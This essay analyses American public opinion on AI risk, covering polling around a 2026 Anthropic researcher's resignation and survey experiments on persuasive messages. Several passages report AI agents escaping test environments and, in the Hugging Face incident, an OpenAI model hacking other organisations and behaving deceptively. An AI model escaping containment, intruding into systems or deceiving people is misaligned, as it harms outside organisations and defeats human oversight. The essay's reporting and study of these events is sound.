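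But several events happened within eleven weeks in the spring of 2023, between two of Pew's surveys. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March. The open letter calling for a pause in AI development appeared on 22 March, and a week later *Time* magazine published an article by Yudkowsky calling for AI development to be shut down. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of the methods behind today's AI, left Google to speak freely about the risks. On 30 May researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction.

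YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI could end the human race. They were no more concerned in November 2023 than in April, before Hinton left Google and the extinction statement was published. Two of the year's most authoritative warnings therefore caused no lasting rise in concern detectable in the polling, although they may have caused a brief one in the summer.

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) suggests that Hinton's warning in the spring of 2023 had to persuade people on its own merits, because most people were still astonished by ChatGPT, data centres were not yet a political issue, and there was no public anger for it to draw on.

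### More incidents in the news

Reports of harm from AI have become far more common since then. The best-known count comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. That count rose from 92 incidents and hazards a month in 2022 to 324 in 2025.

This is a count of news stories. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the data come from a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and clusters those about the same event. The monitor then selects the clusters that concern harm from AI or a risk of it. The count therefore misses harm that no journalist hears of, such as a company's software wrongly rejecting a thousand job applicants, and it can rise without any increase in harm if journalists take more interest in AI.

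The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. If that holds for the whole period, news about AI grew faster than news about its harms. Someone who followed the news in 2025 would then have seen many more alarming stories about AI than in 2022, but an even larger increase in stories about products, profits and share prices.

The subjects of these stories also change. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts them into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes take up a growing share of the coverage, some shrink, and others come and go, a pattern that most resembles Downs's attention cycle. A shrinking share doesn't mean that a problem is going away, because total coverage has grown. A theme that fell from 20% of the stories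 in 2022 to 10% in 2025 would still have grown from about 18 stories a month to 32.

Americans' general concern jumped in 2023 and then stayed level while the count kept rising. So more bad news about AI does not seem to be enough to raise concern, at least when the stories are about many unrelated things.

### The resignation

Over the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed several security incidents in which their AI agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. However, one employee's resignation drew more attention than any of these incidents.

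On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher with almost no public profile, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic after a few months there. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and had previously spent about three years at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, that they were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

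Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* notes that Coxon said he was revealing nothing hidden about what the industry's leaders believe. Yet the post was seen 100 million times within two days, according to Associated Press' *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported over 150 million views on the afternoon of 10 September, and the newsletter Understanding AI reported over 170 million the following week, so almost nine-tenths of the views counted by then came in the first two days or so. A view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, and one person can account for several.

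Several people in the industry backed Coxon rather than dismissing him as a junior employee with a grievance. By the next morning Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI do what people intend), had replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%. Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team in late August, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

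Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and within days the heads of rival AI companies said development should slow down. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI runs on, said he admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible, according to *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal profile reprinted by Hindustan Times. President Trump said the only guardrail the United States needed was a "strong and smart" president, and China accused the American executives of fearmongering.

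### From a post to the dinner table

The story started both on social media and in the press. Coxon had given *The Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted, so the newspaper had an article ready. CNN interviewed him the same day, and CBS and Fox News followed. Within about 48 hours the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and in Britain a former Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

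Celebrities spread it to audiences who don't usually read about AI policy. The singer Sheryl Crow wrote about it on Instagram, the gossip outlet TMZ asked the actor Matt Damon about human extinction, and the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel wondered on air why people weren't taking the subject more seriously.

By the end of that week the subject had reached private conversations. Another Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times also carried, describes two parents approaching Congressman Josh Gottheimer at his daughter's hockey match to ask what was going on. At a Bible study in Miami, a worship leader told the minister that it felt "next level" because it was everywhere in the press and no longer isolated. This is close to what the theory of pluralistic ignorance predicts, since the worship leader was reacting to how many people were talking about AI as well as to what they were saying.

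Records of what people did are consistent with the anecdotes. Views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold and set a record for the page. Nate Soares's publisher told him that his book with Yudkowsky had sold more copies on the Wednesday than it usually sells in a week. Palisade Research, a safety nonprofit funded mostly by grants, received several donations from individuals, including one of $40,000. Looking something up takes more effort than scrolling past a post, and buying a book takes more still, so these are better signs of interest than the 170 million views. They don't show how many of these people were worried, or how many had been worried already.

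The message changed as it spread, as the theory of social amplification would predict. Patrece Lucas, a mental health counsellor in Detroit, sent the CNN interview to her group chats to support her own view that people trust AI too much and should use it less, which wasn't Coxon's point. Some friends agreed with her, and others thought she was being "the weird friend". A company that sells compliance software to makers of medical devices heard from about half its customers that week, but they were worried about errors and hackers. Few of these people repeated the argument that AI companies are racing towards a machine they can't control.

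The reporters were also looking for people who were talking about AI, so their examples can't show how common such conversations were. An executive coach spoke to about a dozen chief executives at an event in the San Francisco area that Thursday, and none of them took the threat to humanity seriously.

### What the polls measured

Pollsters began surveying the public almost immediately. The table gives the main American results from that month, with the pollster's earlier figure where it had asked the same question.

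| Poll | Dates (2026) | Question | Result | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September | Risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate | – |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | AI's impact on society | 39% negative | 36% in August |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast | – |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned | – |
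| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | AI in people's day-to-day lives | 53% more harm than good | 55% in March |

The two highest figures about human survival have no earlier results to compare with, and they depend heavily on wording. In the Politico poll of 2,064 adults, 17% thought it "almost certain" that AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a "moderate" one, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Politico summed this up as 63% of Americans saying that AI could destroy humanity one day. Common Dreams repeated the figure but used the word "fear" in its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The figure falls to 37% without the people who chose "moderate", some of whom may have a chance of a few per cent in mind and not be especially afraid.

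The Quinnipiac University Poll asked about concern that AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 38% were very concerned. In April only 18% had told YouGov that they were very concerned about AI ending the human race. These results don't establish that concern doubled in five months, because the pollsters use different samples and saying that a technology could potentially threaten survival is a much weaker claim than saying that it will end the human race. A majority had also been reported before. In October 2025 YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults for Yahoo, and the technology site Android Central reported that most Americans thought AI would destroy humanity one day. In the same survey 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Many people must have agreed, or nearly agreed, with both statements, which suggests that they didn't hold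 either view very firmly.

Answers to the two questions that had been asked before changed very little. The Reuters/Ipsos poll surveyed 1,277 adults online, with a margin of error of three points, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. If the August poll had a similar margin, the true change could be anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven. Quinnipiac's figure on harm in daily life fell two points, which the university described as little changed.

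In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the story that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. If the whole three-point rise came from those people, and nobody moved the other way, about one in 23 of them became negative about AI (3 ÷ 69). With a seven-point rise, it would be about one in ten. Most people who followed the biggest AI safety story so far either already had a negative view of AI or did not change their view.

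Opinion of AI was already getting worse before September. Semafor reported a poll by Gallup and Bentley University in which nearly four in ten Americans thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% the year before. That increase took a year, but it is larger than any change pollsters measured between the periods just before and after the resignation. In February, 63% of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. Pointer (2026) reports in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* that the AP-NORC figure in late September was 64%. The two questions were worded differently, so the match may be partly luck, but it gives no sign of a jump.

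The resignation may still have had an effect. General questions about harm may miss a change in views on extinction in particular. YouGov's question on the end of humanity is the best guide to that, and its September figures show more concern than in 2023 among liberals but not among conservatives. People may also have changed what they want from the government without changing how they feel about AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people and wanted development to slow down but not stop. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said a slowdown would be a good thing and 13% said it would be bad. Support for slowing development was also broad in 2023, when about six in ten backed a six-month pause.

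### Warnings that did not spread

Coxon's argument was old, and better-known people had already made it. The table lists the main warnings from inside the industry, along with one film.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10–20% | Wide press coverage, no lasting surge |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike leaves OpenAI, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million views |
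| 2024 | William Saunders tells a US Senate committee that he left OpenAI because he had lost faith in it | Little notice outside the field |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic, writing that "the world is in peril" | About 1 million views in 48 hours |
| March 2026 | Daniel Roher's documentary *The AI Doc* | Mixed reception |
| July 2026 | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies ask the US government to support ways of pacing development | No comparable public reaction |
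| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic | Over 150 million views in about two days |

Sharma's resignation is the closest match to Coxon's. He left the same company seven months earlier, for similar reasons, and announced it on the same social network. Coxon's post had roughly 150 times as many views after the same length of time. Sharma warned of AI among other dangers and wrote partly about personal integrity, while Coxon named a single outcome and a date. That may have made Coxon's message easier to repeat, but the wording alone is unlikely to explain a 150-fold difference.

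Unlike a social media post, the documentary had an Oscar-winning director, Roher, and a film can take an hour and a half to explain the subject. Roher said he had expected the film to have more impact. In the week after Coxon's post, friends and relatives began calling him to ask how serious the risks were. The film hadn't changed since March, so something else must have prompted their new interest.

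Saunders spoke in the most official setting of anyone on the list, a Senate hearing. But a hearing reaches senators and the journalists who cover them, and in 2024 anyone else had little reason to pass the story on.

### Why this one spread

In an interview with *Wired*, Coxon attributed the response to his warning to timing. People had spent the summer reading about AI agents that companies had failed to contain, so he was describing something that already seemed to be happening. The newsletter Interconnects argues that the events of 2026 had made people more receptive than they were to earlier warnings. Lichtenberg also points to anger about data centres, which most people came to share only in February and March 2026, just as Sharma was leaving Anthropic.

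This explains why Hinton and Leike had less effect, but not why the July letter also had less. Its signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. They wrote it after the first of the summer's incidents had become public, when most Americans already opposed having a data centre nearby. If accumulated incidents were enough, the letter should have caused at least a small surge. Perhaps a request to support "deliberately pacing" AI is too mild to alarm anyone, or perhaps a person who quits makes a better story than a list of names.

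The agreement of insiders probably did more. Lichtenberg counts it among the few things that were plainly different this time. When someone leaves a company and criticises it, the company normally denies the charge or says nothing, leaving readers to pick a side. Here the head of the relevant research team said publicly within a day that the charge was true. In Granovetter's terms, a second person had joined almost immediately, which makes it easier for a third to join. Hubinger's post also spread very widely. But serving insiders had signed the July letter too, so agreement may have mattered only when combined with a blunt claim.

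Coxon also gave up shares in Anthropic by resigning, which can make a warning more believable. Employees have to stay for six months before they own their shares, and he left after four, so he would gain nothing if his statements raised the company's value by making it look more powerful. This answered a common suspicion that AI leaders who warn of extinction are trying to market their products. In the Politico poll, 26% of Americans thought so, while about half thought the leaders mean it. But what he gave up can't be the main explanation, because Saunders, Leike and Sharma also gave up their jobs, and Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI.

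Allies of the Trump administration and the technology industry suggested instead that a network of nonprofits had worked with Coxon on his exit and amplified it to win regulations that would favour the largest companies. Parts of this are true. Coxon took advice from friends and from people in the AI safety community before he left, and they quickly shared what he wrote. Some of their organisations have funders connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long worried about AI. There was also the newspaper exclusive, and the podcaster Joe Rogan released an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, on the same day.

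Coxon replied that he had consulted others who had left AI companies but had made the decision himself. He said nobody expected the posts to spread so far, and that "a response like this is not the sort of thing anyone can manufacture". Interconnects takes a middle position, calling it "opportunistic media coordination" and not a mass political campaign. That seems about right. The same people had been trying to get attention for years, and they had presumably shared Sharma's post too. A network can help a message start to spread, but if these people could produce 150 million views at will, they would have done so earlier.

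The remaining explanation is chance, which probably deserves more weight than most of the commentary gave it. Lichtenberg describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more of them repeat it. Whether a cascade starts can depend on which accounts share a post in its first hour. On this view, if the same week had played out again, Coxon could have had only a million views, and a later warning would have drawn the attention instead. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of the reaction is not evidence of whether Coxon was right.

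Only one of the seven warnings succeeded, so any feature unique to it will look like the cause. The most plausible account combines several causes: the summer's incidents and the anger about data centres made a large reaction possible, the insiders' agreement kept it going after the first day, and luck played a large part in which warning triggered it. The incidents and the anger would still have been there for the next person to resign, so luck probably affected when a surge happened more than whether one did.

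### Was it a panic?

Bode (2026) argues in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that there is no evidence that software will kill everyone, that the people who claim this lack the experience to judge, and that news sites repeated the claim because fear brings in advertising money. Bode also thinks the coverage distracted people from real problems such as corporate power and regulators who no longer function. Part of this criticism is misplaced, because it treats the warning as a claim that software will become conscious, whereas Coxon was writing about companies losing control of very capable systems. The complaint about the press is stronger. According to the Wall Street Journal report, most experts in the industry don't expect extinction, but someone who saw only the headlines could easily have thought they did.

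Interconnects, whose author works on AI models, considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing but takes cyberattacks and biological risks seriously. It expects the episode to push people towards extremes, with enthusiasts for fast development dismissing every safety concern as mass delusion. Forlini objected that Coxon had left people anxious without telling them what to do. If Downs was right that attention fades as people lose heart, it is likely to fade sooner when they don't know what to do.

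"Panic" describes the news coverage better than the public's reaction. People who panic change their behaviour or their minds, and in the polls very few had changed their minds. The share with a negative view of AI rose by three points, the smallest change most polls can detect, while coverage of AI rose many times over.

### What lasted until November

The surge was strongest for about two weeks. On 15 September the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon headlined the same forum in Washington to demand action on AI. Maxime Fournes, who heads the campaign group PauseAI, told supporters that this was the kind of chance they had dreamed of. But the House of Representatives had just begun a seven-week recess before the midterm elections, so Congress could not quickly respond with legislation. At the end of the month the large AI companies signed a voluntary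 agreement with the White House to review their own safety and let outsiders review it. Trump, who called the warnings a "hoax", described the agreement as a "constitution" by which the companies would police themselves.

Public opinion in October was similar to September's. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll that month, a third of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. This is close to the 37% who had told Politico that the risk was significant or almost certain, although the questions differ. Even after a month of headlines about extinction, it was still the danger that the fewest people rated as high.

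The same poll can't be compared directly with the Reuters/Ipsos poll to trace a trend. It found that 57% thought AI was bad for society, while 39% had a negative view in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. Reuters/Ipsos respondents could say that they weren't sure, and about half of them either did so or gave no answer. In the October poll, nearly everyone chose good or bad. The extra 18 points could come entirely from people who had no firm opinion but had to choose.

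By November, some of the coverage had shifted from Coxon's warning to Coxon himself. At Stanford University on 9 November, a professor asked him why he had kept his OpenAI shares, which Coxon himself called "blood money". He answered, "I like money, bro," according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, and added that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave Anthropic. After several days of ridicule, he promised to give the value of the shares to AI safety organisations. The warning had been believable in September partly because he did not stand to profit from it, so the episode probably made it somewhat less believable to people who were still paying attention.

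Some activity continued. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading after a record sale, protesters gathered outside its headquarters in San Francisco to demand a ban on AI that can build its own successors. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) quotes Coxon as saying there that AI safety was now "a political problem" and that only political action would slow the companies down.

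However, voters still did not consider AI one of their main problems. In September, it remained at 1% in Gallup's open question and ranked eleventh of 16 issues for the midterms. Earlier in the year, in a conversation published by The Argument, Kobe Yank-Jacobs asked what would make AI matter more to the public and worried that it would take a crisis. The resignation got most of the country to follow a story about AI safety without anybody being hurt. It reached the Senate and the late-night shows, but people still put prices and the state of the government ahead of AI.

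## Experiments: what information changes people's minds about AI

Nobody can know what Americans would have told pollsters in September 2026 if Jacob Coxon had kept his job. Survey experiments provide such a comparison by randomly assigning people to read a warning or not, then asking everyone the same questions. Random assignment puts roughly equal numbers of worriers, Democrats and chatbot users in each group. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the warning probably caused the difference.

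A small experiment can reliably detect only large effects, because chance can produce bigger differences between small groups. The margin of error on a difference between two percentages is about 4 points with 1,000 people in each group and about 14 points with 100.

Survey experiments leave out much of what happens to a warning in ordinary life. Participants read it once, alone, and usually for money. They don't hear it again or see whether their friends take it seriously, and no war or election competes for their attention. Repetition and worried friends could make the real effect larger than the measured one. It could also be smaller, because people may be distracted by other news or scroll past a warning that paid participants have to read.

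Researchers have run few experiments on what information changes people's minds about advanced AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that 12.4% used survey experiments, while nearly 60% relied on ordinary surveys. AGI was almost absent from the studies.

### Does a nearer date cause more worry?

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected machines to be able to replace many kinds of workers, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The forecast date for this "transformative AI" was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group saw no forecast. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, rated their worry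 about losing work, and said which government policies they supported.

According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), forecasts with nearer dates generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the group that had not, but the same views on policy. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes the increase in concern as modest.

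Of the three forecasts, only the one for 2060 significantly raised worry about losing a job when each was tested separately. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more believable than a forecast of disruption within two years, but the difference could also be due to chance. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and the margin of error on a difference between two of them was about 5.6 percentage points. An effect of five or six points could easily be statistically significant in one group but not in the other two, so the result doesn't establish that the distant date worked better than the near ones.

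The experiment casts some doubt on the idea that AI ranks low among public priorities because its effects seem far away. Moving the date from 36 years ahead to two years ahead did not measurably increase worry. Perhaps AI still seems remote because people haven't yet seen it affect anyone they know, and reading an earlier date doesn't change that. The share of Americans expecting fewer job opportunities rose steeply between Quinnipiac University's two polls, so a year of news, layoffs and conversations with colleagues may have influenced people more than reading a single paragraph did.

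### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

Some critics say that warnings about extinction from AI distract the public from harm it is already doing, such as biased decisions and fake videos. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 in Britain. Participants saw five news headlines with their opening lines, either all about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, all about its present harms or all about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the subject would differ between groups.

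The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved the average answer, compared with the control group. An asterisk marks the results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

| Outcome | Scale | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000) | June 2024 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
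| AI can cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Immediate harm is likely within ten years | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, testing each hypothesis at the 5% level would produce three or four "significant" results on average by chance. The only result that clearly supports the critics is the estimate of −0.42, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger experiment a month later.

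Reading about extinction therefore made people take it a little more seriously, while their worry about present harms did not consistently fall and, if anything, rose in some cases. This is evidence against the idea that people have a finite pool of worry, at least among different worries about AI. People still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

But critics are often talking about attention in newspapers and legislatures, which an experiment where people read five headlines in one sitting can't measure. Front pages have limited space and committees hold a limited number of hearings, so extinction risk could displace bias or deepfakes there even if readers can worry about all three.

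### Which argument, and from whom

Even if people can worry about several dangers at once, campaigners have to decide which to mention first. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw each message about three times.

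Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, and existential risk ranked last overall. Existential risk was last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should mobilise the public around everyday harms. They think talk of extinction fails partly because people avoid reminders of their own death, but a ranking of messages doesn't test that explanation.

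We also can't tell from a ranking whether any message changed anyone's mind, because every respondent saw a mixture of all the themes and there was no comparison group that saw no messages. Each theme had only three messages, and mental health ranked low largely because respondents disliked one line, about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt what was real. In focus groups, people who cared a great deal about jobs rarely connected the threat to politics. They thought it was up to them to retrain.

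*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal poll by the research group AI Impacts, gives another reason to be wary of asking people which message is compelling. About 570 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out humanity or leave it largely powerless, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. One argument was a decoy, which was labelled as an argument that AI might threaten humanity but only predicted that AI would contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, though it was among the worst at raising their estimates.

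In the main round of 500 people, about 100 (20%) raised their estimate, about 75 (15%) lowered it, and the rest kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If the people who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would happen about 7% of the time. So the real effect of reading one argument may have been close to zero.

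In an earlier version, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimate while only 7 raised it. News reports usually quote someone who disagrees, so an experiment that presents only one side may find an effect that ordinary coverage would cancel.

Of all the arguments, an appeal to expert opinion did worst. It mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5%, but the average participant had already said 24%. A commenter on the results pointed out that such a reader would have a reason to lower their estimate. The same appeal might alarm someone who had started at zero. The private questionnaire also didn't measure what people feel able to say to one another, so the result doesn't directly test Katja Grace's suggestion that a respected person's statement does more than a technical advance to make worry acceptable.

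More direct tests of the messenger keep the message the same and change only who delivers it. Meijuan Zhang's *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) provides the raw data from one such experiment with 635 Chinese adults. The experiment attributed information about AI risk to one of six sources, including scientists, governments, AI companies and an AI. With only about 106 people per source, it can detect large differences in trust or fear but not small ones.

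How researchers measure a change in concern can affect the result as much as the message does. Noah Wilson asked 100 Americans to read one of four texts about catastrophic risk, each taking about three minutes, and 79% then said the text had made them more concerned. That is about four times the share who raised their estimates in the AI Impacts poll. Wilson asked people how the text had affected them, which invites a polite "yes", and did not include a group that read something else. Twenty of the participants were friends and family. The effects of the four texts did not differ significantly, although a story about gradually losing control had the highest average effect.

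Longer or more vivid material might have a larger effect. After 500 people each read or watched a media item about the risk of human extinction from AI, their average estimate of that risk rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos appeared to raise awareness more than articles did. But when *Let's Get Reel* (2026) compared an AI-generated video with three written versions of a scenario about international relations, the video did not produce the strongest emotional reactions, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

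### Describing a real incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports one of the clearest reactions to a message about AI risk. In the summer of 2026, Engagious tested a script in favour of AI safety rules on separate focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each sentence.

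In late July the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed environment, hacked other organisations and behaved deceptively. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that the July groups had dismissed as guesswork seemed plausible to both liberals and conservatives in the August groups.

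The August participants also began to mention films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. This fits Seth Herd's prediction that people already have a frightening idea of AI from films and need only a reason to think such a machine exists. However, Engagious had added a line to the script admitting that AI risk sounds like Hollywood, which may have prompted these mentions.

Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts. The July and August groups were different people, focus groups are small, and the new script had other changes, such as replacing a claim that AI makes people "dumber" with one that it is dehumanising. A proper test would randomly assign half the people to hear about the incident and half to hear from the executives, and keep the rest of the script the same.

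Even so, the groups help answer a question that Yudkowsky and Soares raise about the Lemoine effect, which is whether people have become hardened to AI incidents or just haven't heard of them. Participants mostly hadn't heard, and they reacted strongly when they did. This also complicates Coxon's own explanation for the September surge, that people had spent the summer reading about escaped AI agents. If these groups were typical, most Americans in the second half of August still didn't know about one of the most serious cases.

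The incident seems to have affected what people believed more than what they wanted done. In July, participants already supported all six policies in the script, including government testing of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Menon and Zhang similarly found that concern about jobs rose but support for policies did not. If concern and policy support can change separately, campaigners who want a law may not need to make people more worried first.

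### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a talk at Harvard University by Nate Soares on the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, answered the moderator's questions and objections for about 35, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Soares and the moderator, Greg Kestin, both ran the event and wrote the study.

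The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, a net change of about 11 people. The share who agreed at all, strongly or less strongly, rose from 93% to 96%. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

There was no control group, so we can't attribute all of the change in opinion to the talk. People who have just listened to an hour-long argument may feel they ought to agree with it, even in an anonymous poll. The results also leave out half of the audience. Kestin and Soares could have addressed part of the problem by having a random half of the audience hear a talk on another subject first, then asking both halves the same questions at the same time.

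The Harvard audience was also far from typical, as 93% already agreed with the statement about a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters polled on it in July 2023. The event could therefore win few new supporters and could mainly make mild ones firmer.

The most informative result is how the change varied with what people already knew. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

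| Had heard or read about AI as an existential risk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Two experts lowering their estimates is too small a sample to prove anything, but other evidence also suggests that people who know the field are hard to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and gave participants readings on AI safety. Their concern rose slightly afterwards, but the increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

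After the headlines of September 2026, fewer people are new to the argument. If newcomers react most to warnings, a talk or article that would have moved many people in 2024 may move fewer now, unless it contains something new, as the Hugging Face story did for the focus groups.

Little is known about how long these effects last. Hoes and Gilardi questioned each participant only once, Kestin and Soares repeated their survey straight after the event, and Menon and Zhang note that their design can't follow individuals over time. In an experiment on another subject, conversations with an AI increased people's support for transgender rights, but the gain had shrunk a week later. If worry about AI fades at a similar speed, a single warning would barely affect the results of an annual survey.

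### The lake that stopped freezing

The experiments so far varied the dangers, dates or incidents that participants read about. Another approach keeps the facts the same and changes only how people see them. This approach matters for AI because AI improves with every release, and people tend to get used to slow change.

*Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change* tested whether evidence such as a lake no longer freezing affects people more than temperatures do. The idea came from Princeton, New Jersey. According to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the town has had few dramatic climate disasters, but residents told Grace Liu, then a student there, how much they missed skating on Lake Carnegie, which had stopped freezing over. Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 Americans about a fictional town with cold winters. A randomly chosen half saw a graph of the town's average winter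 temperature from 1939 to 2019. The others saw a graph showing only whether its lake had frozen in each of those years. Each temperature graph was paired with a lake graph that had an equally strong trend.

People who saw the lake graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw the temperature graph. They also thought the temperature had changed more, although only the other group had seen temperatures. The result held when Liu and colleagues added a trend line to the temperature graph, and when they used records from five real lakes.

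A follow-up experiment with 398 people suggests why. Liu and colleagues asked participants whether their graph contained a point where the pattern clearly changed. Among those who saw a lake graph, 73% said it did, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. Neither graph had such a point, because the researchers had generated both with a constant rate of change.

A computer model made a similar mistake. For each year i, it calculated how likely it was that the pattern had switched from one setting, θ₁, to another, θ₂:

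P(switch at i | data) ∝ P(data up to i | θ₁) × P(data after i | θ₂)

With temperatures, the model can fit a mild winter as ordinary variation around the same average, so no year stands out. The lake data show only whether the lake froze each year. When a long run of years with freezing is followed by a long run without it, a sudden switch fits the data well, and the model tends to place that switch in a particular year.

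### From points on a scale to people

To interpret a difference of 0.9 on a ten-point scale, researchers often divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary. Here the standard deviation is about 2.25, so the result is 0.9 ÷ 2.25 = 0.40. The published version of the study, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), gives the same figure, with a range from 0.26 to 0.54.

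We can estimate the share of people this represents by assuming that a rating of 8 or more means "badly affected" and that ratings follow a bell curve. On a continuous scale, ratings above 7.5 round to 8 or more.

1. The average in the temperature group is 6.6, so the cut-off of 7.5 is 0.40 standard deviations above it. About 34% of a bell curve lies beyond that point.
2. The average in the lake group is 7.5, exactly at the cut-off, so 50% lies beyond it.
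3. The lake graph therefore adds about 16 people in every 100 to those who call the town badly affected.

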